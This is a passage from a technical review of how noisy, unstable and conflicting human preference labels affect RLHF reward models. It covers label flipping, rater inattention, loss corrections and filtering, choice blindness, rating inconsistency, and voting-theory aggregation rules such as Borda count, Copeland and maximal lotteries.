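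*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly gradual decline. A reward model scored 0.843 on RewardBench, a standard test, when trained on the original labels, 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were randomized, 0.757 when half were, and 0.532 when all were. Random labels are right half the time by chance, so randomizing a quarter or half of them corresponds to flipping about 12% or 25% in Wu's experiment.

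Flipping the labels of particular pairs gave a different result. Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the widest margins in one experiment and the 30% with the narrowest in another. Reversing the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, while reversing the close ones nearly destroyed it in both reward models. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing more to what a reward model learns. That explanation is incomplete, because the Bradley–Terry loss produces an even larger gradient for a clear pair with the wrong label. The test was also harsher than ordinary inattention, because Wu reversed every one of the selected close pairs, whereas raters who can't tell two responses apart still get about half of such pairs right.

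Wu then used the corrupted reward models for best-of-N sampling on 200 prompts, with N between 1 and 64, and scored the chosen responses with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. By these reference scores, the benefit of choosing from more responses shrank as corruption increased and disappeared when half the labels were flipped. Every corrupted model's own scores still rose with N. This is inevitable because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of 32, even if the scores are meaningless, but it could mislead developers who watch only those scores.

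The reference scorer was a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, including whatever errors the dataset already contained. The experiment therefore measures how far corrupted reward models depart from an uncorrupted one, which may differ from how much worse people would find the responses.

### Limited attention

A rater who chooses between two answers almost at random may be looking at two equally good ones, or may have missed a serious mistake in one of them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates these cases with a model based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it:

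log-odds of choosing A over B = d + a × gap

Here the gap is the difference the rater would perceive after careful study. The attention multiplier a is close to zero when the important difference is hard to notice. The default d covers anything that makes the rater favor A regardless of A's merits, such as its position on the screen.

Suppose one of two medical answers gives a dangerous dose in its last line, so the careful gap is 4. Raters skim, so a is 0.1. If d is zero, the log-odds are 0.4 and 60% of raters choose the safe answer. Raters paying full attention (a = 1) to two answers with a careful gap of 0.4 would split the same way, so a Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of 0.4 in both cases.

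Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have careful rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters pay little attention when A is one of the options and close attention when they compare B with C. With suitable attention levels, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The majority is right in every pair, but B wins most often overall, so it gets the highest fitted reward, 0.12 above A. The misspelled answer in the earlier example about hard comparisons had the same effect.

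Xing proves that choices alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the estimated rewards are correct except for their scale. But if each response has its own default, such as the appeal of a familiar layout, the Bradley–Terry model may fit the choices perfectly and still include that appeal in the estimated reward. A larger reward model or more data of the same kind doesn't correct this error.

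Even when a is known, inattention means developers need more labels. If the careful gap is 2, finding the better of two responses with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 2 labels with full attention and at least 82 when a is 0.1. When attention is already low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

Xing's model predicts that real choices won't fit a single score per option. In Chatbot Arena votes between 32 language models, the log-odds differed from those implied by the best-fitting scores by more than chance would explain. The difference was small, and pooling votes from different people and prompts could also have caused it.

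Response times may provide some of the missing information. Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but almost no information about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But raters of text may also answer quickly because they skimmed, so someone who never reaches the dangerous dose could choose as fast as someone with a clear preference.

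### Correcting, repeating and filtering labels

If developers know the flip rate ε, they can correct the loss for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula used in robust DPO:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · loss(label as recorded) − ε · loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the reward model scores the better response 2 points higher and 20% of labels are flipped. The ordinary loss is 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a wrong one. The corrected losses are −0.54 and 2.79, and their 80/20 weighted average is 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss with no flips. As the flip rate ε approaches 50%, the denominator in the correction approaches zero and the corrected loss becomes useless.

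The formula assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, so it can't remove a bias towards length or agreement. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from its features. This is more realistic, but it needs an assumption about which features cause errors and which ones raters really value, since Xing's result rules out learning this from the choices alone.

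Such methods are also hard to test on real preferences. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels in existing datasets, either at random or in favour of shorter responses, but the original labels it treated as clean already contained errors. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids this problem in its simulations by generating labels from a known reward, but those simulations use no human choices.

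Developers can also collect several labels for each pair and use the majority label. The table shows how often the majority is right if raters err independently.

| Chance that one rater is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |

Labeling a pair repeatedly works well for occasional slips but poorly for close pairs. When most raters make the same mistake, as in the last row, repetition makes the labels worse. Estimating the exact choice probability takes even more labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that estimating it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes between 81 and 97 labels per pair if the probability is between 30% and 70%.

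They propose filtering instead. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, discarded the pairs to which it gave the smallest gaps, and trained a new reward model on the rest, which they used to train three language models with PPO. They then measured how often each model's responses beat the chosen responses in the test data, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share of pairs kept by the filter |
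|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

These gains are large, although the researchers picked the best subset after seeing the results. They also had GPT-4 label 512 pairs 12 times each. All 12 labels agreed for more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the widest gaps, and for fewer than 40% in the fifth with the narrowest. So the filter seems to remove many unreliable labels. But performance generally fell when the filter removed more than about half of the data. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the reward model learning an oversimplified version of the preferences.

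This supports the main objection to filtering, which is that it discards hard cases along with bad labels. A reward model trained on choices by raters who missed the dangerous dose will also give that pair a small gap, so the filter removes it. A wrong label that reflects a common bias, such as choosing a long and empty answer over a short and accurate one, may get a large gap and stay in the data. *RLTHF* describes a related problem, in which the predicted gaps of wrong labels and hard pairs overlap, so no threshold separates them.

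To build a dataset of grammar corrections, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) kept pairs on which three AI judges were unanimous and discarded those on which they split two to one. Four people then rated 50 pairs of each kind and reached a consensus on 31 of the retained pairs and 19 of the discarded ones. The AI label matched their consensus on 24 of the 31 and 11 of the 19. The discarded labels were therefore worse on average, but the filter also removed many pairs that people could judge, since the raters agreed on the better correction in more than a third of the discarded pairs.

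*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs where participants had rated one response "much better" than the other, because the other choices were too inconsistent. A test filtered this way can't measure how well a model handles subtle differences.

A better use of the filter may be to decide which pairs need more careful work. *RLTHF* sends hard pairs to human annotators and uses AI labels for the easier ones. If the difficulty comes from inattention, those annotators also need more time, access to sources or help checking facts, because more people skimming the same two answers would mostly repeat the original mistake.

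## Whether a stable preference lies behind the choice

Calling a label an error assumes that the rater would make a particular choice after careful thought. This assumption holds better for some pairs of responses than for others.

- Between two answers about a drug dose, a rater wants the correct one but sometimes misreads. The choice is a noisy report of a settled preference.
- Between two goldfish poems, a rater may form a view only while comparing them, from whatever stands out, such as a joke or a clumsy rhyme. Psychologists call this a constructed preference.
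- Between "Hello! How can I help?" and "Hi there! What can I do for you?", a rater may have no preference at all and pick one because the task requires it.

All three choices look the same in the dataset. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that developers should find out which kind of choice they have before deciding how to combine the choices. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but they are concerned about questions of values, harm or tone.

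### Answers without opinions

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews, yet the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 answers. If people had been slowly changing their minds, the predictions for 1960 should have been worse. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions on the question and the rest answered more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People seem to give them to be cooperative, or to avoid looking ignorant.

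It is hard to tell from a single repeat whether raters have a stable preference. Suppose they make the same choice 68% of the time when they see a pair again, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Perhaps they always have a preference and report it correctly 80% of the time. Or perhaps 36% of choices rest on firm preferences and the rest are random, with half of those matching by luck. Showing the pair a third time doesn't help, because both explanations predict three identical answers in 52% of cases. With six showings, the first explanation predicts six identical answers in 26% of cases, and the second predicts them in 38%.

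(The 68% may also make raters look less stable than they were. Participants could answer "about the same", and moving to that answer from a slight preference would have counted as a change.)

### Preference reversals

Constructed preferences can be quite regular. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people's choices between gambles often contradict the prices they put on those gambles. Suppose one gamble offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 30% chance of $30. Both are worth $9 on average. Many people would choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to give more weight to the odds when they choose and to the size of the prize when they name a price.

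No single set of rewards fits both answers, since the choice implies a higher reward for the safer gamble and the prices imply a lower one. The answers still aren't random, because people respond to real features of the gambles, but how researchers ask the question affects which features count most. If raters do the same, a developer who asks for scores could learn a different ranking of responses than a developer who asks for comparisons.

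### Raters who don't notice a swap

In the 2000s, the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly gave them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. This failure to notice is called choice blindness.

Wu tried the same trick on the 50 people who compared responses from HH-RLHF, each of whom judged 20 pairs. For half of the pairs, participants then saw one response under a heading that identified it as their choice, and were asked why it was better. Four times per person, it was the response they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of these 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned.

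Wu then had language models classify the written justifications, without telling them who had objected:

| What the justification referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself ("This is not the answer I selected") | 9% |
| Content from the response the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Content from the response they had rejected | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 35.5% |

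In one case, a participant chose an explanation of how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu concludes that raters' preferences depend heavily on how developers collect them. The justifications only partly support this. In more than a third of swaps, people gave reasons that matched their real choice, without mentioning that the page showed a different response. Only 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped text. Eleven people objected at least once, and nine others never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

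Participants may have stayed silent for ordinary reasons. The page told them what they had selected and didn't let them see both responses again, so they may have trusted it over their own memory. Objecting also takes effort and earns nothing. Weak memory could explain other cases. The page appeared less than a second after the choice, which left little time to forget, but a rater can remember wanting the clearer answer without remembering its exact words. Some swaps may also have been hard to spot, because Wu excluded only pairs with almost identical texts.

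Wu argues that it doesn't matter whether people noticed the swap and kept quiet, because the training data would be equally corrupted. But normal labelling software records the original choice without swapping it, and a rater who fails to defend that choice a moment later might still make it again the next day. To find out, Wu would have had to show participants the same pairs again, which the paper leaves to future work.

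What people do after a swap is better evidence that preferences are constructed. In experiments Wu cites, people who had been misled into defending a face were more likely to choose it later, and reversing people's answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote. Preferences that change this easily can't have been very settled, though nobody has shown the same effect with AI responses.

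### The same person, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets, both made up of ratings rather than choices between pairs. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100, without seeing any responses.

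Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items by using a language model to convert the prompts into lists of numbers and measuring how closely the lists matched. They called a person's ratings inconsistent if the scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. They also report that the typical PRISM participant contradicted themselves on 56% of similar pairs, and the typical PluriHarms participant on 37%.

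The 56% figure is probably misleading. It is close to the rate Ghafouri and colleagues found in a much larger set of about 44,000 pairs of PRISM ratings, which they seem to have matched by prompt alone. PRISM participants rated up to four responses to their opening prompt, so this set probably includes many pairs of different answers to the same question, which participants can score differently without contradicting themselves. According to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), participants gave the responses they chose an average of 82 points and the others 54.

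The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. The 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in four of these pairs differed in ways that should affect the score. In a pair about animal cruelty, for example, one prompt was more graphic than the other. The remaining three pairs are a better test because their prompts made roughly the same request in different words. For these, 17% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points, and another 12.5% by 16 to 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version.

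This is good evidence that wording affects some people's ratings, but it depends on the prompts being equivalent, which a single researcher judged. In one pair, both prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app, but one asked for detailed steps while the other ruled out exploiting the weaknesses. A rater could reasonably score them differently.

### What the 44 cases show

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs to 44 in which the same person gave different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. They then read each case and classified it by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it.

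| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal answer on whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Misreading or confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

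Ghafouri and colleagues reason that nobody could have strong views about a routine greeting, whereas the answer about Kanye West could seem balanced one day and evasive the next. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and they take this as a sign that their categories capture something real. But they had used the content to decide whether a preference was plausible, so the pattern is partly a result of their method. They also acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores. And because they started from inconsistent ratings, the 57% share of non-attitudes does not measure how common these are in the whole dataset.

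Ghafouri and colleagues describe these scores as ratings from separate occasions, but some were probably given on the same screen. After the opening prompt, Kirk and colleagues showed participants two responses from one model at each turn, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. In one case, a participant thanked the model for its advice and gave 100 and 50 to identical replies that mentioned tips on investing. Such a specific reply seems unlikely to have come up in two separate conversations. If the replies appeared side by side, the participant had to choose one to continue, and may have moved the sliders apart just to do so. The different scores would then reflect a choice made without a preference, rather than a change of mind.

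A rater can score responses inconsistently and still choose between them consistently. For example, a rater might give responses A and B scores of 80 and 60 on Monday, then 60 and 40 on Tuesday. Both scores fail the 15-point test because they dropped by 20 points, but the rater prefers A each time. Another rater who gives them 52 and 48, then 48 and 52, passes the test while reversing their choice. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that sliders add some noise because they require more thought than ranking. The rates of inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms therefore don't measure error rates in pairwise data.

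### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistency changes the result when developers combine many people's ratings. For this they grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance of the same number of their scores picked at random

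A ratio of 1 means a person's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most people's average ratio was below 1, so their scores tended to vary less within a theme.

The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five people for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it scored above 50 for harm. When they excluded the less consistent half of participants, those with the highest ratios, the majority label flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that including inconsistent people makes the combined judgement more lenient, so the inconsistency doesn't average out.

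However, the ratio doesn't directly measure whether people contradict themselves. Suppose one person gives 90 to a mild prompt about animal cruelty and 95 to a graphic one, and another gives them 30 and 90. If their other scores vary equally, the second person has the higher ratio and is also more lenient. But both may have settled views, with the second drawing a sharper distinction between the prompts. This could explain some of the link between inconsistency and leniency.

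Excluding a random half of the participants would also flip some labels, because the result of a close vote depends on who votes. The simulation did not test this, but it did include panels drawn only from the less consistent half. These changed the label of 11 prompts, compared with 17 for panels from the more consistent half. So the 18.6% shows that the choice of raters matters in small panels, but not how much of the change is due to unstable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering people this way would produce a better reward model.

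### Could ordinary noise explain this?

One objection is that unstable choices can still be useful. If a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a random utility model treats this as a weak preference for A, and developers can train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, since the rater may be weighing different things they care about. They worry that a random utility model treats choices caused by wording or screen position the same way.

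Choices with no preference behind them do little harm if they are random. They split evenly, so the reward model learns a gap of about zero between the two responses, which is right for a rater who doesn't care. Like other errors, these choices mislead when they consistently favor one side, for instance if raters habitually pick the response on the left and the better-known model's response always appears there.

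Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different problems need different remedies. They say developers should discard non-attitudes, ask more carefully when people are constructing preferences, and fix the task when people misunderstand it. Others might suggest a richer noise model, with separate parameters for each rater and each item, but a single measure of noise would hide the differences between these problems.

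But a good noise model could capture some of these effects. For example, if developers randomise the order of responses, they can estimate the effect of screen position and remove it. This requires varied data, so a richer model depends on the kind of checks that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. A richer model also can't determine which wording of the question developers should trust. If response A wins 75% of the time when raters are asked which response is more helpful, and 40% when they are asked which they would rather receive, a model can fit both results, but someone still has to decide which to train on.

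Inattention is a simpler explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who pass attention checks are also inconsistent, and that inconsistency varies with the wording and content of the prompt. People are therefore unlikely to be ignoring the task completely, but someone who skims can pass an attention check and still react to the most alarming words in a prompt. Giving people more time and a second reading would help to test this. If their scores for the two reactor prompts moved closer together, skimming was probably part of the problem.

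### Repeats, rewording and order reversal

Suppose response A wins 75% of the time when it appears on the left. The table shows what three explanations predict if developers repeat the comparison, reword the question without changing its meaning, or move A to the right.

| Explanation | Exact repeat | Reworded question | A on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled preference with random errors | 75% | 75% | 75% |
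| Preference constructed from the wording | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| No preference, but a habit of picking the left response | 75% | 75% | 25% |

Repeating the same comparison can't separate these explanations, because if each answer is independent, raters contradict their earlier choice 37.5% of the time in all three cases. Researchers can detect the constructed preference by rewording the comparison and the habit by reversing the order of the responses. Position can have a large effect when people have no other basis for choosing. Wu describes an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by differences they thought they saw, and none mentioned position.

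Real cases don't always fit the table. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a choice that changes on an exact repeat is a sign of a non-attitude, while one that changes after a rewording is a sign of a constructed preference. But all 44 of their cases involved identical content, and they still classified 14 as constructed. A constructed preference can change on an exact repeat because a different consideration can come to mind the second time. The direction of the changes may be more informative. If a new wording moves many raters the same way, they are probably responding to something in the text, because raters with no preference have no reason to move together.

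These checks can be fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't just remember their answers. At 50 cents per label, adding 500 repeats to a job of 10,000 labels would cost $250. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify someone who guesses but not to compare ordinary raters. A rater who gives the same answer 68% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50% to 85% on 20 repeats.

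People can give stable judgements about AI responses when the question has a clearer answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated some of the pairs again after a long delay and in the opposite order, every rating was within one point of the original. Staying within one point is a looser test than making the same choice twice, and judging similarity is different from stating a preference. Still, the result suggests that unstable preferences don't come only from an inability to judge text consistently.

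Developers should be careful about rewarding consistency. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses payment schemes based on how often annotators agree with their own earlier labels. These schemes don't penalise unusual views. But a rater with no real preference could earn more by adopting a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer response, and would then pass tests that use repeats, rewording or order reversal. An "unsure" option, which Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend, lets such raters answer honestly.

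None of these checks can show whether two raters are judging by the same criterion. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. The two can then disagree on every pair even if each is perfectly consistent.

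## Disagreement between raters

Raters who never contradict themselves can still disagree with each other, because they want different things or understand the task differently. A standard reward model still gives each response a single score, which has to combine these conflicting judgements. The highest-scoring response may not be the one most raters prefer.

### One reward for two groups

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to replace a faulty light switch. Response A gives the steps, response B gives the steps with safety warnings, and response C refuses and recommends an electrician. Sixty percent of raters dislike warnings and dislike refusals even more, so they rank A first, B second, and C last. The other 40% worry about accidents, so they rank B first, C second, and A last. Each rater always chooses the response they rank higher.

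If raters compare each pair equally often, the choices and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model look like this:

| Comparison | Actual share choosing the first response | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted reward is highest for B, which is 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C, although most raters prefer A to B.

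As with the misspelled answer earlier, the fitted rewards rank the responses by total wins. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the fitted model reproduces every response's average win rate, apart from a small correction if training also penalises large rewards. These averages are 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C. B gets the highest reward because it wins every comparison with C, even though it loses most of its comparisons with A.

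If developers compare only A and B, A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's. A also ranks first if more than half of all comparisons are between A and B and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs. So the ranking depends on which pairs developers compare and how often they compare each one.

Paraphrases can also change which answer ranks first. If the dataset also contains three paraphrases of B, and raters choose at random between versions of the same answer, B's average win rate falls to 58% while A's stays at 60%, so A moves into first place. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In their test on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the raters, near-copies changed the rewards much less than in standard training.

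### Borda count and hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) connect this behaviour to the Borda count, a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter places below it. With 100 raters in the light-switch example, B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses in Borda order if the data are unlimited, every pair is equally likely to appear, and the reward model can give any response any score.

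They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model. In the example, it is the rater's group. It could also be the criterion a rater was told to use, the day of the week, or a passing lapse of judgement.

Hidden context matters most when one group cares much more than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar example with numbers. One response is worth 1 to 90% of people and −10 to the other 10%, who find it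 offensive. A second response is worth 0.5 to everyone. The first response wins 56% of comparisons and gets the higher fitted reward, even though its average value is −0.1.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the responses' average values, or even the order of those values, from comparisons alone. The fitted order matches the order of average values if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, independently of the others. That condition fails for the Pell Grant because it matters a great deal to some students and little to others.

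The average isn't obviously the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the small group with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the Borda count limits such a group's influence. B is also a defensible choice in the light-switch example, since nobody ranks it last. The stronger objection to the Borda count is that developers usually haven't chosen it, and its result depends on which other responses are in the data.

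Raters can also manipulate the ranking. Suppose the 60% who like A pretend to rank B last. B's average win rate falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A comes first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters may have an incentive to do this, but not that anyone has done it. Contractors who see a few scattered pairs would find it hard to coordinate, but users who give feedback on a product they care about might try.

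To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a spread of possible rewards instead of one number. They used HH-RLHF, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in reward after training on the helpfulness data alone, 77% on the harmlessness data alone, and 53% on both. The drop suggests that the method detected the conflict between the two criteria, although the training data didn't label which criterion applied to which pair.

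They also tested whether the reward models preferred harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving them.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Spread of rewards, both, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

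The cautious score is close to the lowest reward in a response's spread, so it penalises answers that do well by one criterion and badly by the other. Most of the benefit came from this cautious scoring. With ordinary scoring, the same model gave the harmful answer the higher score 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard reward model did.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives in voting

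In voting theory, independence of irrelevant alternatives applies to rules for combining many people's preferences, whereas Luce's axiom applies to one person's choices. The voting condition requires that the group's ranking of A and B depend only on how each person ranks A against B.

A group can violate the voting version even if every member satisfies the other version. In the light-switch example, removing C doesn't change how any rater would choose between A and B, but it changes which has the higher fitted reward, from B to A.

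No voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy independence, follow unanimous preferences, and prevent any single person from always getting their way. Majority votes on each pair satisfy independence, but they can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. If a third of raters rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A.

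*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by letting the group's choice be a probability distribution over responses. A maximal lottery is a distribution that no other distribution beats, on average, when a response drawn from each is put to a majority vote. If one response beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always picks it. In the circular example, it picks each response a third of the time.

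They tested this by asking Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to name its favourite colour. The simulated raters had the same preferences as those in the light-switch example, with blue, red and green in place of A, B and C. The researchers generated 2,048 comparisons from these preferences. They trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with a self-play method that approximates a maximal lottery.

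| Simulated preferences | Standard RLHF | Approximate maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue only | Blue | Blue |
| Red, blue and green | Red | Blue |
| Circular | One arbitrary colour (green) | Each colour about a third of the time |

This confirms that the reversal carries over from the reward to what a trained language model writes. But the test is very small, with one prompt, three one-word answers and no human raters. A larger drift penalty would also keep the model from putting nearly all its probability on one colour.

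### Taking a majority vote on each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, propose a simpler remedy, in which developers collect several labels for each pair, keep only the majority's choice, and fit the Bradley–Terry model as usual. The rewards then rank the responses by how many rivals each one beats by majority vote, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the light-switch example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first. Xiao and colleagues prove that this method always puts a response first if it beats every other by majority vote, provided all raters have ranked all the responses.

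The method discards the size of each majority, so a 51% win counts as much as a unanimous one. It also needs many more labels, which Xiao and colleagues name as its main limitation.

They also suggest why standard RLHF works well despite the Borda result. Developers usually collect one label per pair, so every recorded majority is unanimous and standard training is already equivalent to the paper's method. A response that wins all of its recorded comparisons gets the highest reward.

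But this guarantee applies to the recorded labels, which may not match what most raters prefer. Suppose a different rater, picked at random, labels each of the three pairs about the light switch. A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% each response wins once. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once, which in effect pools their single labels, so I expect the average win rates to matter again. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of RLHF here largely incidental.

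Under both the maximal lottery and the Copeland rule, the language model should always produce A in this example, so the 40% who prefer B never get their preferred answer. Xiao and colleagues therefore describe another goal, in which the model produces answers in proportion to the size of each group, here A 60% of the time and B 40%. They prove that fitting a reward in the standard way doesn't always achieve this. With no starting model to take into account, the Bradley–Terry rewards in the example correspond to producing A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%.

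If 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a model can give each answer at those rates. This is fairer in one sense, but a random draw often gives people the answer the other group prefers. If users are like the raters, they get their preferred answer 52% of the time on average, compared with 60% if the model always gives A. To do better than that, the model has to know or ask what each user wants.

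### Why raters disagree

How much this matters depends on whether raters really want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The paper counted a pair as diverging if raters favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

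The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
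| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref pair, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response used 356 words to discuss the factors to consider, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. Another prompt, which asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, could reasonably be read in two ways. One response described itself as a server, and the other imitated the server's command line.

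Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences instead of rater error. They find that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Their conclusion is probably right for many pairs, but the evidence is indirect because they inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask the raters. Raters might disagree about two responses of different lengths because one rater missed a mistake, for example. When three of the researchers sorted the same 50 pairs from each dataset by cause, they agreed moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6. In HelpSteer2, the preferences also came from subtracting separate helpfulness scores, which may have added some noise.

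The scores from their reward models didn't reliably reflect these disputes. The researchers trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores after combining the raters' judgements. On average, it scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they diverged, and 0.86 when most of them called it a tie. The gap was 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite responses. The model therefore scored disputed pairs a little closer together than agreed ones, but much further apart than ties.

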